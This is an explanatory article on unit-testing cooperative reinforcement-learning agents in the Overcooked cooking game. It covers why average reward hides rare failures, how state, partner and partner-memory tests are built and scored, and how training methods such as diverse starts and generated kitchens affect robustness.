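# Unit tests for the robustness of cooperative agents: testing unusual states, unexpected partners and partners that must be remembered

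## Why average reward can miss failures of cooperation

A cooperative agent is a program that works with a partner, often a person, towards a shared goal. A unit test puts the agent in a hand-built situation where a person can easily tell what it ought to do, and records whether it does that. Software engineers have long tested ordinary programs this way, because a faulty program often gives the right output on nearly every input and the wrong one on a few. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) applied this method to agents that play a cooking game with a partner. They wrote tests for unusual states of the game, unexpected partner behaviour, and partners that an agent can understand only by remembering what they have done. They did so because the usual measure, an agent's average score over many games, can stay high even when the agent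 fails completely in rare situations.

### The game

The cooking game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, to study how well agents coordinate with people. Two cooks in a grid kitchen take onions from a dispenser, put three in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, fill a dish with it and carry the dish to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and nothing else scores. At every time step, each player takes one of six actions: move in one of four directions, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. For example, a cook holding an onion can use "interact" to put it on a counter or in a pot.

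Researchers call each kitchen map a layout. In a cramped layout, the cooks bump into each other. In another, neither cook can reach everything a soup requires, so one has to hand things across to the other. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers that use the game to study how agents work with partners they have never met.

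### What average reward measures

A *state* describes the whole game at one time step: where both cooks stand, which way they face, what they hold, what is on the counters and what is in the pots. A *history* consists of all states and both players' actions so far. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each of the six actions, given the history and the current state. The reward is *shared*, so both players always receive the same points.

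Knott and colleagues treat the game as a two-player Markov decision process. That is a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and the two actions. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy and $\rho$ for the partner's. With the partner's policy held fixed, the agent's expected reward is

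$$J(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the actions of the agent and the partner, $R$ is the shared reward and $H$ is the last time step. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later points count for slightly less, and with $\gamma = 1$ the sum is the final score. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the mean over all the ways the game might go, given the randomness in the starting state, the kitchen and both players' choices. Researchers estimate this mean by averaging the agent's scores over many games, and that estimate is the average reward.

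The formula applies to one partner and one distribution of starting states, and changing either can change the result. To the agent, a fixed partner is a partly hidden part of the kitchen, because the agent sees the partner's moves but not the rule behind them. The agent's policy therefore uses the history, since the agent can't tell from a single snapshot whether a partner who is standing still is thinking or has left the keyboard.

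### How the agents learn

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. As the agent plays, a training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual and lowers the probability of the rest. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that takes an encoding of the state and outputs a probability for each action. Agents rarely make deliveries early in training, so Carroll and colleagues at first also gave points for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced this bonus to zero. Knott and colleagues observe that once a policy has found one good way to earn points, training gives it little incentive to explore the rest of the state space, so it may behave poorly there.

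The simplest choice of training partner is a copy of the agent itself, an approach called self-play. It needs no human data and has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent is guaranteed 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent relies on its partner to choose well, for a shared 8 points, but if the partner errs, both get 1, the worst result available. Assuming that the other player will play perfectly is therefore safe in the first game but not in the second. Copies of one agent also settle into habits that only they share. On a ring-shaped layout, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents whose policies worked only when traffic moved in one direction, and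 these agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Behaviour cloning instead uses recordings of people to train a network to predict the action a person took in each recorded state. The trained network can then act as a human-like partner in any number of practice games. However, it resembles a person only in states like the recorded ones. A small error can take it into a state that no recording covers, where its next error is likely to be larger. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three time steps in the same position.

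### The 2019 experiments

Carroll and colleagues measured how much reward agents lose when their partner is not a copy of themselves. For each of five layouts, they gathered about 16 games between pairs of people and split the games into two groups. They cloned a human model from the first group to use in training, and a second model, the human proxy, from the other group to stand in for a real person in evaluation. They compared agents trained in self-play, agents trained in a small population of learning agents, agents trained with the first human model as their partner, and the first human model itself. For the learning agents, they averaged results over 100 games of 400 time steps and repeated the training five times.

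The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the proxy they struggled to match even agents that simply imitated people. The proxy was a weak cook, which limits the score any agent can reach with it, but this explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with the proxy itself scored far higher with it. Agents trained with the first human model came closer to that higher score than the self-play agents did. In the notation above, $J(\pi,\pi)$ was high and $J(\pi,\rho)$ was low, and measuring the first more precisely would not have revealed the second.

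The same result held with real people, but it was weaker. Sixty participants each played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model beat both alternatives on three layouts and roughly tied with the better one on the other two. Carroll and colleagues guess that people narrowed the gap by adapting, which the proxy could not do. In the most cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents would carry a finished soup along one fixed route even with a person in the way, and people learned to stand elsewhere.

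The result also depended on which games counted. The researchers removed 41 games because the person took no actions, the recording was too short, or the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. They suggest that the people who watched or obstructed the agent may have been trying to find out where it would break. The advantage over self-play was statistically significant without these games (p = .01, where p is the chance of so large a difference between equally good agents) but just missed the usual threshold with them (p = .06). Removing them is easy to defend when comparing averages among willing partners, but it discards some of the study's most useful games for judging robustness, since an agent in real use will meet people who wander off or block the way. Knott and colleagues later wrote a test with a partner who never moves.

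It is still debated why scores fall with a new partner. Carroll and colleagues considered whether training with a human model helps only because it shows the agent a wider range of states, and thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found strong evidence for it, at least when both players are programs. They trained ten agents separately in self-play. On the Counter Circuit layout, these agents averaged 163 points when paired with themselves and 59 when paired with one another. They then trained ten more, again only in self-play, but started the practice games from states that mismatched pairs had reached. These agents averaged 140 with one another. This suggests that most of the drop came from unfamiliar states and much less from incompatible plans.

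Gessler and colleagues found that in Cramped Room, the simplest layout, ordinary self-play agents scored 257 points with unfamiliar partners and 259 with their training partners. Yet when they played in the same kitchen with the demonstration agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, and left plates on several counters, those agents stopped making progress. They stood in corners, or picked up an onion and put it down again and again. These were different agents, so the results do not prove that any one agent had both a near-perfect average and a total failure. But they are a reason to doubt that a high average in this kitchen shows an agent can cope with a few stray plates.

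### The arithmetic of a rare failure

A worked example with made-up numbers shows how little a rare failure moves the mean. Suppose an agent and its partner score 200 points in an ordinary game. Suppose also that in 1 game out of 200 some situation arises, say a counter full of plates, in which the agent stalls from the start and the pair score 0. The mean is then

$$\tfrac{199}{200}\times 200+\tfrac{1}{200}\times 0=199$$

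The failure lowers the first agent's average reward by only one point. A second agent that never stalls but is slightly slower and scores 198 in every game would rank below the first, even though most people would rather cook with the second.

The tester may not see even that one-point drop. The chance that 100 independent test games all avoid the situation is $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%, and in those cases the measured mean is 200. If the situation turns up once, the mean drops by 2 points. But if ordinary scores also vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 20 points, the value of one soup, the mean of 100 games will vary by about 2 points through chance alone. In actual use, 10,000 games would produce about 50 complete failures.

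Checking individual games for failures, as well as their mean reward, helps, but a rare failure may not occur in the games tested. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent games is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, which is near the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate after $n$ games without a failure. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials that report no side effects and have more than 30 participants, but warns that detecting no events does not show a treatment to be harmless.

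A run of 100 games without a failure is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of 3%, six times the rate in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 200 takes about 600 games without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A simulator can run that many games when both players are programs, but the bound then applies only to that partner program and to the simulator's starting states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a deep RL policy may look robust because its developers tested it only on the scenario they had trained it on.

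The same mismatch between testing and use appears for language models, on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical evaluation has hundreds to thousands of queries while a deployed model answers billions a day, so testers can miss failures even if the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure. A test set of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, but ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred.

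### Why playing with people does not settle it

Knott and colleagues tried the natural remedy of letting the agent play with the people it is meant for, but gave it up as a measure of robustness after preliminary experiments. People differed so much, and their play was so noisy, that the researchers could extract very little signal "without huge sample sizes".

Later studies have paired agents with dozens of human players. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports on 40 participants who played 60-second games, and attributes the lower scores of teams with a human member to the participants' varying experience of the game. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people to play with each of six kinds of agent. That was enough to find significant differences in average score, but it is a small sample for detecting rare failures. By the rule of three, 73 games without a given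 failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 4%, or 400 failures in 10,000 games.

People also make up for their partner's weaknesses. The participants who learned to keep clear of a headstrong agent raised the team's score, so part of that score is due to them. The total may also stay the same when the division of work changes. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who cooked with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes rather than load the pots, with no visible change in the team's overall performance.

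A larger sample would reduce the noise, but it would not answer Knott and colleagues' other objection, that putting an agent into use changes the situations it meets. The states in a game depend on both players' moves, so a new agent leads even an unchanged partner into new states. Partners seldom stay unchanged, because people learn an agent's habits and adjust to them. Some, like the participants whose games Carroll and colleagues removed, deliberately get in the agent's way to see what it will do. The rule of three applies only if later games come from the same distribution as the test games. If use changes that distribution, $3/n$ bounds the failure rate only among games like those in the test, and the rate among later games could be higher.

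Knott and colleagues therefore test rare situations directly. A designer who can imagine a counter full of plates can start the game in that state, rather than play 200 games in the hope of reaching it, and watch what the agent does.

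## How a situation becomes a test that can be passed or failed

A kitchen with plates on every counter is a starting state for a game. To turn it into a test, a designer must also decide what the agent should do and how long it may take.

### Unit tests in ordinary software

Bender's *Testing Overview*, a chapter of a book on software engineering at Google, describes an automated test as a small piece of code that sets up an environment, calls an isolated part of a program, usually with a known input, and checks the result. His example tests a calculator program by having it subtract 5 from 2. The engineer writes down the right answer, −3, beforehand, so nobody has to judge the result when the test runs. Engineers collect hundreds or thousands of such tests into a suite and rerun it whenever someone changes the code.

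These tests work best when the same input always gives the same result. A test is "flaky" if it passes on some runs and fails on others for no visible reason, and Bender warns that even a few flaky tests in a suite of a couple of hundred can waste a lot of time. When a small test fails, it also tends to be easy to understand what is wrong, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 12. Unit Testing*.

A trained agent's policy assigns probabilities to actions, so the agent may pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, even if neither it nor the kitchen has changed. The agent also has no small part that a tester could call separately, because one neural network chooses every action. The "unit" in Knott and colleagues' tests is therefore a situation that the whole agent has to deal with. The designer can learn from a failure which situation the agent handles badly, but not why.

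### From a situation to a pass rate

Knott and colleagues describe three steps: list situations, make each one concrete, then study trained agents to find more situations. The *tested agent* is the trained agent being evaluated, and the *partner* is the other cook, usually a simple scripted program. The *success criterion* is the behaviour that counts as a pass if it occurs within a time limit. A *rollout* is one run from a starting state to the end of the test. The full procedure, including scoring, is as follows.

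1. List situations that differ from one another in kind, covering both unusual states of the kitchen and unusual behaviour by the partner.
2. Turn each situation into one or two concrete cases. Choose a layout, place both cooks, decide what they hold and what is on the counters and in the pots, and choose a program for the partner.
3. Write down the success criterion. If the right response would not be obvious to a person with enough time to plan, discard the case.
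4. Classify the test by asking whether the success criterion depends on the partner and, if so, whether the tested agent needs to remember the past.
5. Make several versions of the case with slightly different starting positions.
6. Watch trained agents play, and play with them. Take any new situation that seems to cause trouble back to step 2.
7. Run the tested agent on the finished tests and record whether it meets the success criterion in each rollout.
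8. Divide the number of successes by the number of rollouts. The result is the *pass rate*.

In one test, for example, the partner is holding a dish, a pot on the left needs an onion, and the tested agent is in the best position to fetch one. To pass, the agent has to pick up an onion and put it in the pot before time runs out.

The initial list of situations can be loose. Knott and colleagues considered soups that nobody had delivered, counters full of objects, and an agent holding something useless. For partners, they considered an expert, a beginner, someone who prefers to deliver the soups, and someone who has stopped playing for a while. Neither the expert nor the beginner appears under that name in the finished suite, perhaps because it is hard to name one thing an agent must do in the next few seconds if all we know is that its partner is a beginner.

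For step 6, the researchers trained agents by the methods they planned to compare. They watched some of the agents' games and played several themselves, deliberately behaving in ways that would be uncommon for a person and steering the game into states that training had probably not covered. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but it also makes low pass rates more likely, because the researchers added some situations after an agent had struggled with something similar. A pass rate of 40% on the suite therefore does not mean that the agent would fail in 60% of ordinary games.

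The notation for expected reward also serves for the pass rate, with $\pi$ and $\rho$ again as the two players' policies. Let $T$ be the time limit and $s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(K)}$ the starting states of one test. If each starting state counts equally, the quantity that the pass rate estimates is

$$q(\pi)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\left(\text{success by time } T \,\middle|\, s_0=s^{(k)},\pi,\rho\right)$$

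In a unit test, the designer chooses the starting states and the partner, and each run is scored as a pass or a fail instead of by points. The stall that lowered average reward by only one point in the earlier example can reduce the pass rate to zero on a test designed to catch it. Knott and colleagues ran 50 rollouts on the unit tests and used the average proportion of successes as the score, which is subject to sampling error.

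The researchers took two precautions against writing bad tests. They had developed the method on the kitchens from the 2019 experiments, so they designed four new layouts and wrote new tests for them, in case the method suited only the old ones. They also ran the tests on a planning agent, a hand-designed program that lists the tasks to be done, chooses one and plans a path. It scored higher than the trained agents on all three kinds of test, which suggests that the tests can be passed. The result is weaker evidence that other people would agree about the right responses, because the same team designed both the program and the tests.

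### Does the right response depend on the partner?

The first step in classifying a test is to imagine replacing the partner with one who plays differently, while keeping the kitchen exactly as it is, including what the partner is holding. If the success criterion stays the same, the test is a *state test*, which Knott and colleagues call a test of "state robustness". In the onion test, for example, a slow partner and a fast partner both already hold the dish, so the tested agent should fetch the onion in either case.

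If the success criterion would change, the designer asks whether the tested agent needs to know the partner's past behaviour to respond well. If it does not, the test is a *partner test* ("agent robustness"). In one such test, the agent stands in the way of a partner that is carrying a soup and insists on delivering it. With a more flexible partner, the agent might reasonably keep going and let the partner walk around it, but this partner will not give way, so the agent has to move. The agent can work this out from the current state, because it can see the soup and moving aside is sensible with either partner.

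A *partner-memory test* ("agent robustness with memory") requires the tested agent to use information from earlier time steps. For example, when its partner has left the keyboard, the tested agent can tell only from the previous time steps that it should take over the work.

The researchers require the success criterion of a state test to be only approximately independent of the partner, because a partner can sometimes make success impossible. For example, one state test requires the agent to deliver a soup that is standing on a counter, which it could not do if its partner permanently blocked the serving area.

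The suite for the four new layouts contains ten types of situation.

| Kind of test | Situation | What the tested agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| State | A soup is on a counter and needs delivering | Pick up the soup and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick up the object |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object for the circumstances | Put the object on a counter |
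| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Adapt and keep playing as normal |
| State | There is an unlikely number of objects on the counters | Play as normal |
| Partner | The agent needs an object, but the partner is blocking its dispenser | Pick up the object from a counter |
| Partner | Both cooks hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object on a counter |
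| Partner | The agent is blocking the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Partner-memory | The partner stays still | Adapt and take over the partner's tasks |
| Partner-memory | The partner takes random actions | Adapt and take over the partner's tasks |

A program can detect at once that an agent has put down an onion, but the response "play as normal" needs a more exact definition. The designer has to choose an event that normal play would bring about in that kitchen, such as an onion reaching a particular pot, and set a time limit for it. The time limit affects the pass rate, because an agent that copes with the clutter but moves slowly will fail if the limit is short, while a long limit gives a confused agent more time to succeed by accident.

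### Why each situation needs several starting positions

Knott and colleagues say that one or two tests per situation would normally be enough for ordinary software. A learned agent needs more because details that should not matter can change its behaviour considerably. Training does not guarantee that the neural network will ignore a plate in a far corner. The researchers had seen their own agents fail when someone put irrelevant dishes on the counters.

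The test designers made several versions of each situation, varying where the counter objects, the tested agent and the partner started. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent always passes from three of five starting positions and always fails from the other two. A designer who tests only one position will report a pass rate of either 100% or 0%, and repeating that test 50 times won't correct the error. Testing all five positions equally often gives a pass rate of 60%.

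The separate results behind that 60% can also help a designer work out what to repair. The agent in the example responds consistently to something about the position. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time from every position has the same overall pass rate but probably a different fault, because its choices vary from run to run.

The designer has to check that each new version still has the same right response. Moving an onion by two squares may be harmless, or it may put the onion next to the partner, who would be better placed to fetch it. Then the success criterion is wrong for the new version, and a sensible agent could fail the test.

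### When more than one response is right

In the onion test, the right response is clear because the partner already holds a dish. If the partner held nothing, the agent could reasonably fetch either a dish or an onion, and the better choice would be whichever one the partner doesn't usually fetch.

Knott and colleagues discarded cases like this, which they found relatively rare. The remaining tests were more than difficult enough for the agents of the time. On a poster about the work, they included the requirement in the first step, where the designer looks for situations "in which desired agent behavior is clear". This makes a failure hard to dispute. If an agent is standing beside the onions but doesn't add the last one to the pot, no one needs to ask whether it had a different plan.

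The disadvantage is that much of cooperation consists of dividing work that either cook could do. Two people in a real kitchen divide it by watching each other, by habit or by one of them waiting. A suite without such cases can show that an agent responds sensibly when its job is obvious, but gives little evidence about how the agent and its partner decide who does what.

For future tests, the researchers propose listing several reasonable behaviours and passing the agent if it does any of them. In the ambiguous onion case, fetching either an onion or a dish would count. This makes the test less strict, since adding an acceptable behaviour can raise the pass rate but never lower it. Suppose a randomly wandering agent has a 20% chance of fetching an onion first within the time limit and a 20% chance of fetching a dish first. It passes 20% of the time if only the onion counts and 40% if either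 object does.

A looser criterion can also hide a failure to cooperate. An agent that always fetches onions would pass every time, even with a partner who does the same, although the pair would then have two onions and no dish. The designer could instead require the two cooks to fetch one onion and one dish between them. That would catch the duplication, but a clumsy partner could then make the tested agent fail. The designer could also give the partner a consistent habit and let the agent observe it before the test begins. The right response would then be clear again, but only to an agent that remembers what it saw, so the case would become a partner-memory test.

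### Earlier test suites in machine learning

Researchers in other parts of machine learning had already borrowed from software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing models that process language. The user draws up a grid of abilities, such as understanding negation, against three types of test. A *minimum functionality test*, modelled on the unit test, is a set of simple examples with known answers. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the model's output, such as replacing one place name with another. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

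The results showed that models can perform well on average and still fail simple cases, the same gap that Knott and colleagues looked for in cooking agents. Two research models that classify sentences as positive or negative were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on ordinary validation sentences containing negation, yet they failed simple negation tests. In the invariance tests, changing a place name altered the output of Google's commercial model in 20.8% of cases, a fault much like that of a cooking agent that stops working when a plate moves to another counter.

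CheckList is also a precedent for accepting more than one answer. For sentences such as "The food is not poor", Ribeiro and colleagues counted both "positive" and "neutral" as correct. A model choosing at random among positive, neutral and negative would fail a third of the time, but Google's model failed 54.2% of the time. The test still exposed a serious fault even though it accepted two of the three answers.

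A user study offers some support for listing situations under headings, as in the first step of the cooking tests. Three groups of six people spent two hours testing a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. People without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as worth investigating, compared with 5.5 for those given a list of abilities to test and 6.2 for those who also had templates for generating examples. The list alone more than doubled the number of bugs found, but the groups were too small for the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 to mean much. The templates had a clearer effect on the number of examples in each test, which was about 198, compared with 7 for people without help. These extra examples serve a similar purpose to the varied starting positions in Overcooked, since a model may handle one form of negation and fail on another.

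A year earlier, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) had released bsuite in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. It is a collection of small experiments that they also compare to unit tests. Each experiment focuses on one ability and gives a score between 0 and 1. In the memory experiment, the agent sees a signal of +1 or −1 at the start and has to repeat it after $N$ steps. $N$ ranges from 1 to 100, so the results show how performance changes with difficulty. One agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, did well up to 30 steps but was close to guessing beyond that, because its training had passed corrections back through only 30 steps. A cooking test with a single difficulty level and a yes-or-no result cannot show at what difficulty an agent starts to fail.

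The largest difference is that Osband and colleagues test learning algorithms, while Knott and colleagues test agents that have finished training. In Osband and colleagues' experiments, the agent learns during the test, over 10,000 attempts at the task. If one of Knott and colleagues' agents could practise with a counter full of plates for 10,000 games, it might well learn to cope, but passing would then be little evidence of how it would handle the next unfamiliar kitchen.

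## Tests of unusual game states

In Carroll and colleagues' version of the game, dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes, so in most kitchens two practised cooks have little reason to leave anything on a counter. Knott and colleagues wrote five types of state test that start the game in less tidy states, and a trained agent may never have seen anything similar during training.

### The five types

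In one type of test, a finished soup is sitting on a counter, perhaps because a cook put it down to do something else. The agent passes if it picks up the soup and delivers it, which earns as much as delivering a soup made from scratch and takes much less work. An agent that walks past the soup has probably learned to deliver soup only as the last step of a fixed sequence, after taking a dish and filling it at the pot.

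Another type of test puts a dish or an onion that the agent needs on a counter, and the agent passes if it picks the object up. If it walks to the dispenser instead, it has probably learned to get that object only from there. The object must be clearly nearer to the agent than the dispenser is, because otherwise fetching a new one would be just as sensible and a failure would mean little.

The agent may also start out holding the wrong object, such as a dish when the pots are empty. A cook can carry only one object, so the agent has to put the dish on a counter before it can help. Putting something down earns no points and is seldom necessary when a game goes well, so training may never have reinforced it. An agent that fails this test cannot recover after picking up an object that turns out not to be needed. This is common with an unfamiliar partner, who may drop the last onion into the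 pot just as the agent arrives with another.

Some tests start the agent in an unlikely place, one where its own routine would not have taken it, given what it is holding and what is in the pots. The agent passes if it carries on as normal. A failure suggests that the policy has memorised a sequence of movements instead of learning how the task works. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) write that agents trained in a single kitchen learn to go to the third square from the left and press "interact", not that onions have to be cooked and delivered. They use this to explain low scores in new kitchens, but a state test can check it in the original kitchen by moving only the agent.

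The agent should play as normal when there is an unusual number of objects on the counters. If it slows down or stalls, its policy is responding to objects that are irrelevant to the task. The designer must leave some counter space free, because an agent with nowhere to put anything down would need to play differently.

A failure suggests one of these flaws but does not prove it. To check, a tester can run the same starting state without the odd feature. If an agent passes with clear counters but fails with seven dishes on them, the dishes caused the failure. If it fails both times, it may be unable to find its way to the pot at all.

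### The onion example in full

In Knott and colleagues' onion example, the partner already holds a dish, so the tested agent is best placed to fetch the onion that the left pot needs. To see why the agent should fetch it however the partner plays, suppose, using made-up numbers, that the agent needs 6 time steps to bring the pot its last onion and the partner would need 12 because it must first put down the dish. If the agent goes, cooking starts at step 6 and the soup is ready at step 26.

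A quick partner will be waiting at the pot with the dish by then. If the agent had fetched a second dish instead, the pair would have two dishes and no soup. A slow partner can pause without causing a delay, as long as it reaches the pot by step 26.

If the partner has left the keyboard, the agent can't use the dish in the partner's hands and will need its own. It should still fetch the onion first, because it can fetch the dish during the 20 steps of cooking without losing time, whereas fetching the dish first would delay the cooking.

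The hardest case is a partner who prefers to carry onions and puts the dish down to get one. The agent still arrives first, at step 6 instead of 12, and the pair end up with a spare onion for the next soup. Leaving the job to the partner would avoid a detour for that onion but delay cooking by six steps. It would also be risky, because the agent does not know that it has this kind of partner.

The condition behind this argument can be written down. Let $Q_\rho(s,g)$ be the expected reward if the agent starts in state $s$, does task $g$ first, and then plays as well as it can with partner $\rho$. A state test needs one task $g^{*}$ for which

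$$Q_\rho(s,g^{*})\ \ge\ Q_\rho(s,g)\quad\text{for every other task } g \text{ and every plausible partner } \rho$$

The word "plausible" rules out a partner who blocks the pot for the whole game. The condition also fails if the partner is empty-handed, so the researchers discarded that version.

The success criterion also needs careful wording. In their list of tests, Knott and colleagues require only that the agent pick up the object it needs, but they describe the onion example as also checking that the agent places the onion. Agents that repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, as Gessler and colleagues observed, could pass under the looser wording but fail under the stricter one.

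### Why an unfamiliar state can break a good policy

Knott and colleagues suggest that their agents failed in such states because they had stopped encountering them during training. Early in training, an agent acts almost at random and leaves objects in all sorts of places. Once it has a routine that earns points, it practises mostly in the states along that routine.

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a well-trained policy gives each unhelpful action a probability of 2%, and that leaving a stray dish takes four such actions in a row: turn to the dispenser, take a dish, turn to a counter, put it down. The chance that this sequence starts at a given time step is $0.02^4$, or about one in six million. In games of 400 steps, a stray dish would appear in roughly one game in 16,000, and several in one game would practically never occur.

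The network still gives a probability for every action in a cluttered kitchen, but practice no longer corrects those probabilities. They can even get worse, because the same parameters determine the agent's behaviour in every state, and a change that improves the routine may alter what the agent does elsewhere.

Gessler and colleagues built a small guessing game that isolates the effect of unfamiliar states. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. The second player, Bob, sees the bulb and guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. The researchers trained ten pairs in self-play. Each pair succeeded together, but the players failed when paired with new partners, because each Bob had learned only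 about the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every Alice. The players had no convention to agree on, so the failures came entirely from states that Bob had not seen.

### Starting practice from recorded human games

If training never reaches certain states, one remedy is to start training games in them. Knott and colleagues did this with a technique they call diverse starts, which takes the starting states from recorded games between two people. The agent then has to learn what to do in the middle of a game, with objects where people left them. It does not have to reach these states by chance first.

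Gessler and colleagues ran a similar experiment with programs, starting practice from the games of mismatched agents, and their results support the general idea. Besides the large gain on Counter Circuit, the average score with unfamiliar partners rose from 138 to 193 points on Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, and from 96 to 198 on Coordination Ring. Some pairs had failed completely on these layouts before, but none did on Coordination Ring afterwards.

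However, those starting states came from games between the same kind of agents that later played together. Human games may not match later use as well, as Knott and colleagues acknowledge. If a person and an agent reach different states than two people do, diverse starts could make the agent robust to the wrong states. For example, two people on a narrow path will usually both give way a little, but an agent that never gives way will push its partner into corners that don't appear in any recording.

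This concern is greater because the researchers removed low-scoring games in which the players did not seem engaged, and distracted players are the most likely to leave a soup on a counter and forget it. This left 28 to 31 games for each of the four new layouts. Diverse starts still raised pass rates in most of the comparisons, so at least some of the human states were the right ones to start from.

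### Changing the kitchen itself

A state test can move an onion, but the walls, pots and dispensers stay where they were in training. Knott and colleagues trained each agent for one layout and acknowledge that robustness to states arguably requires varied layouts too. Several later projects have therefore generated new kitchen layouts automatically.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, tested agents in kitchens they had never seen. The agents first trained for about 400 million time steps in generated kitchens with up to 15 added walls and one or two of each kind of station. The researchers then tested them on the five layouts from the 2019 experiments and on 32 others, including mirrored, rotated and narrowed versions of a simple square room.

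They compared four ways of supplying practice kitchens, and all four did badly. The best, PAIRED, uses a second trained network to design the kitchens. Its agents averaged 13.1 points, less than one soup per game, while agents trained on the test layouts averaged 216.8. Agents that practised in random kitchens averaged 4.2. Part of the problem was that about a quarter of the random kitchens could not produce a soup. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) avoids this by running a path-finding program on each of its 6,000 generated layouts to check that the cooks can reach everything they need.

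The mirrored and rotated kitchens work much like the invariance tests in CheckList, because flipping or turning a room does not change the best way to cook in it. But Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that scores varied widely among these versions. The PAIRED agents averaged 31.5 points in medium-sized rooms but only 4.7 in squeezed ones, and did worst where corridors were narrow or objects were far apart.

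Ruhdorfer and colleagues report both average reward and a "solved rate", the share of games in which the pair deliver at least two soups. The solved rate was 14.6% for the best agents and barely above zero for the rest. Each game passes or fails on a score threshold, which separates purposeful play from luck but does not check whether an agent responds to a situation in a specific way. For example, an agent could deliver two soups while ignoring a third on the counter.

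Jha and colleagues had much more success with a different generator. It takes the walls of one of the five original layouts, removes everything else, and puts a pot, an onion dispenser, a dish dispenser and a serving area where the cooks can reach them. It then adds a second set of stations, chooses starting squares for the cooks and sometimes rotates the room. This gives up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens, all of which can produce soup. The researchers trained agents in self-play for 3 billion time steps and held out the five original arrangements.

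These agents averaged 130.5 points on the original layouts when playing with separately trained agents of the same kind, more than agents that had trained on those layouts. On 100 new kitchens from the generator, agents trained in a single kitchen with two established methods scored zero. Jha and colleagues then trained copies of their agents for another 100 million steps, each in a single kitchen. The copies improved in that kitchen but got worse in the new ones, as would be expected if further training in one kitchen narrows the range of states a policy can handle.

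It is less clear how far the success extends. The new kitchens have the same walls as the practice kitchens, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that this assumes knowledge of the test. In a preliminary check, Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained agents with Jha and colleagues' method and tested them on 32 layouts of their own. The agents averaged 0.46 points. They had apparently learned to cope with moved pots and dispensers, but not with unfamiliar rooms.

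Jha and colleagues also tried varying the partner and the kitchen together, by making the practice partner act partly at random. The average on the original layouts fell to 28.2. Zhang and colleagues later succeeded in varying both by training in two stages. They first trained a population of self-play agents across generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with frozen copies of them, including copies from early in their training. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends on both the kitchen and the partner's move. It outscored Jha and colleagues' agents on the original layouts and on 100 new ones. In a simpler game where two players must meet at the same goal, Jha and colleagues' method achieved only about half as much when both the partner and the goal positions were new.

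Neither team reports whether its agents pass tests of particular behaviour. Jha and colleagues report average returns, ratings from 80 human participants and the number of collisions, which was lowest for their agents. Zhang and colleagues report returns and ratings, and also show how often agents choose each action in a few example states. In one, an agent holding an onion stands below a pot, and some agents in the population prefer to move left while others prefer to move up or use the pot. This comes close to a state test, but the researchers did not specify a correct action because they wanted to show that the agents had different habits.

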